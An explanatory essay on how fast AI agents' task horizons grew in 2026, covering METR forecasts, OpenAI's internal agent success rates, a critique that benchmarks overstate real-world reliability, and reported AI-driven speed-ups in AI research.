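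AI has improved faster than forecasters expected. In mid-January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. She also warned that such estimates had become very noisy. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

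METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

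However, most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when the scoring considers their work as a whole rather than using automatic tests. The November update added tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored these tests found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

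This gap probably exists because developers train models partly by rewarding them for success. That is easy when a program either runs or fails, but much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If this training method is what limits AI, many human jobs will remain difficult for it even as its time horizon on software grows.

OpenAI's records of its own research are better evidence of how agents perform in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring a model's training, 35 percent for launching the training, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems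 that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures of 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis. Because these rates are so uneven, agents are far from perfect substitutes for people, even within one company.

Agents can become useful quite suddenly as they get more reliable. Take a task that needs six hours of a person's time, and assume that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour and that the person has to do the whole task after a failure. The expected human time is then

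1 + 6 × (chance of failure)

| Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Saving on six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (March) | 6.2 hours | −4% |
| 35% (October) | 4.9 hours | 18% |
| 80% | 2.2 hours | 63% |

On these assumptions, using an agent would have wasted time in March and saved about a sixth of the time in October. A firm that tracked only its headcount would have seen no change in March, although the agents were already improving. Even at an 80 percent success rate, a person still has to check everything. If nobody checks a project of ten such tasks, the chance that all ten are right is 11 percent. *You are not a horse* argues that people will keep supervising work such as surgery and aviation because one error can cost far more than cheap labour saves.

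Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case that the usual measures exaggerate what AI can do. After adjusting generously for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that agents are 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) would have predicted tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

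Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave agents performing three to four times worse than the benchmarks imply. Naam also finds that between June and October, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If he is right, the estimate of 20 months to a working year is far too short for ordinary work.

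Progress could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI, whereas tractors did not help to design better tractors. In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. But Anthropic's researchers mainly used the models to assist them rather than replace them.

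Outsiders can't properly check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. But Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

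Use of AI agents inside the AI companies is growing very fast. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, so agents would not be cheap labour for an outside firm paying those prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Yet the company describes people as central to its research and has hired more of them to work on safety.

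These researchers write code, understand the tools and work for companies that sell them, so most other workplaces are probably slower to adopt agents. The measurements also leave out physical work such as nursing and plumbing. AI was therefore not yet a general substitute in late 2026, even for the people who build it. But agents' success rate on OpenAI's longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so agents may later succeed at tasks they fail today.
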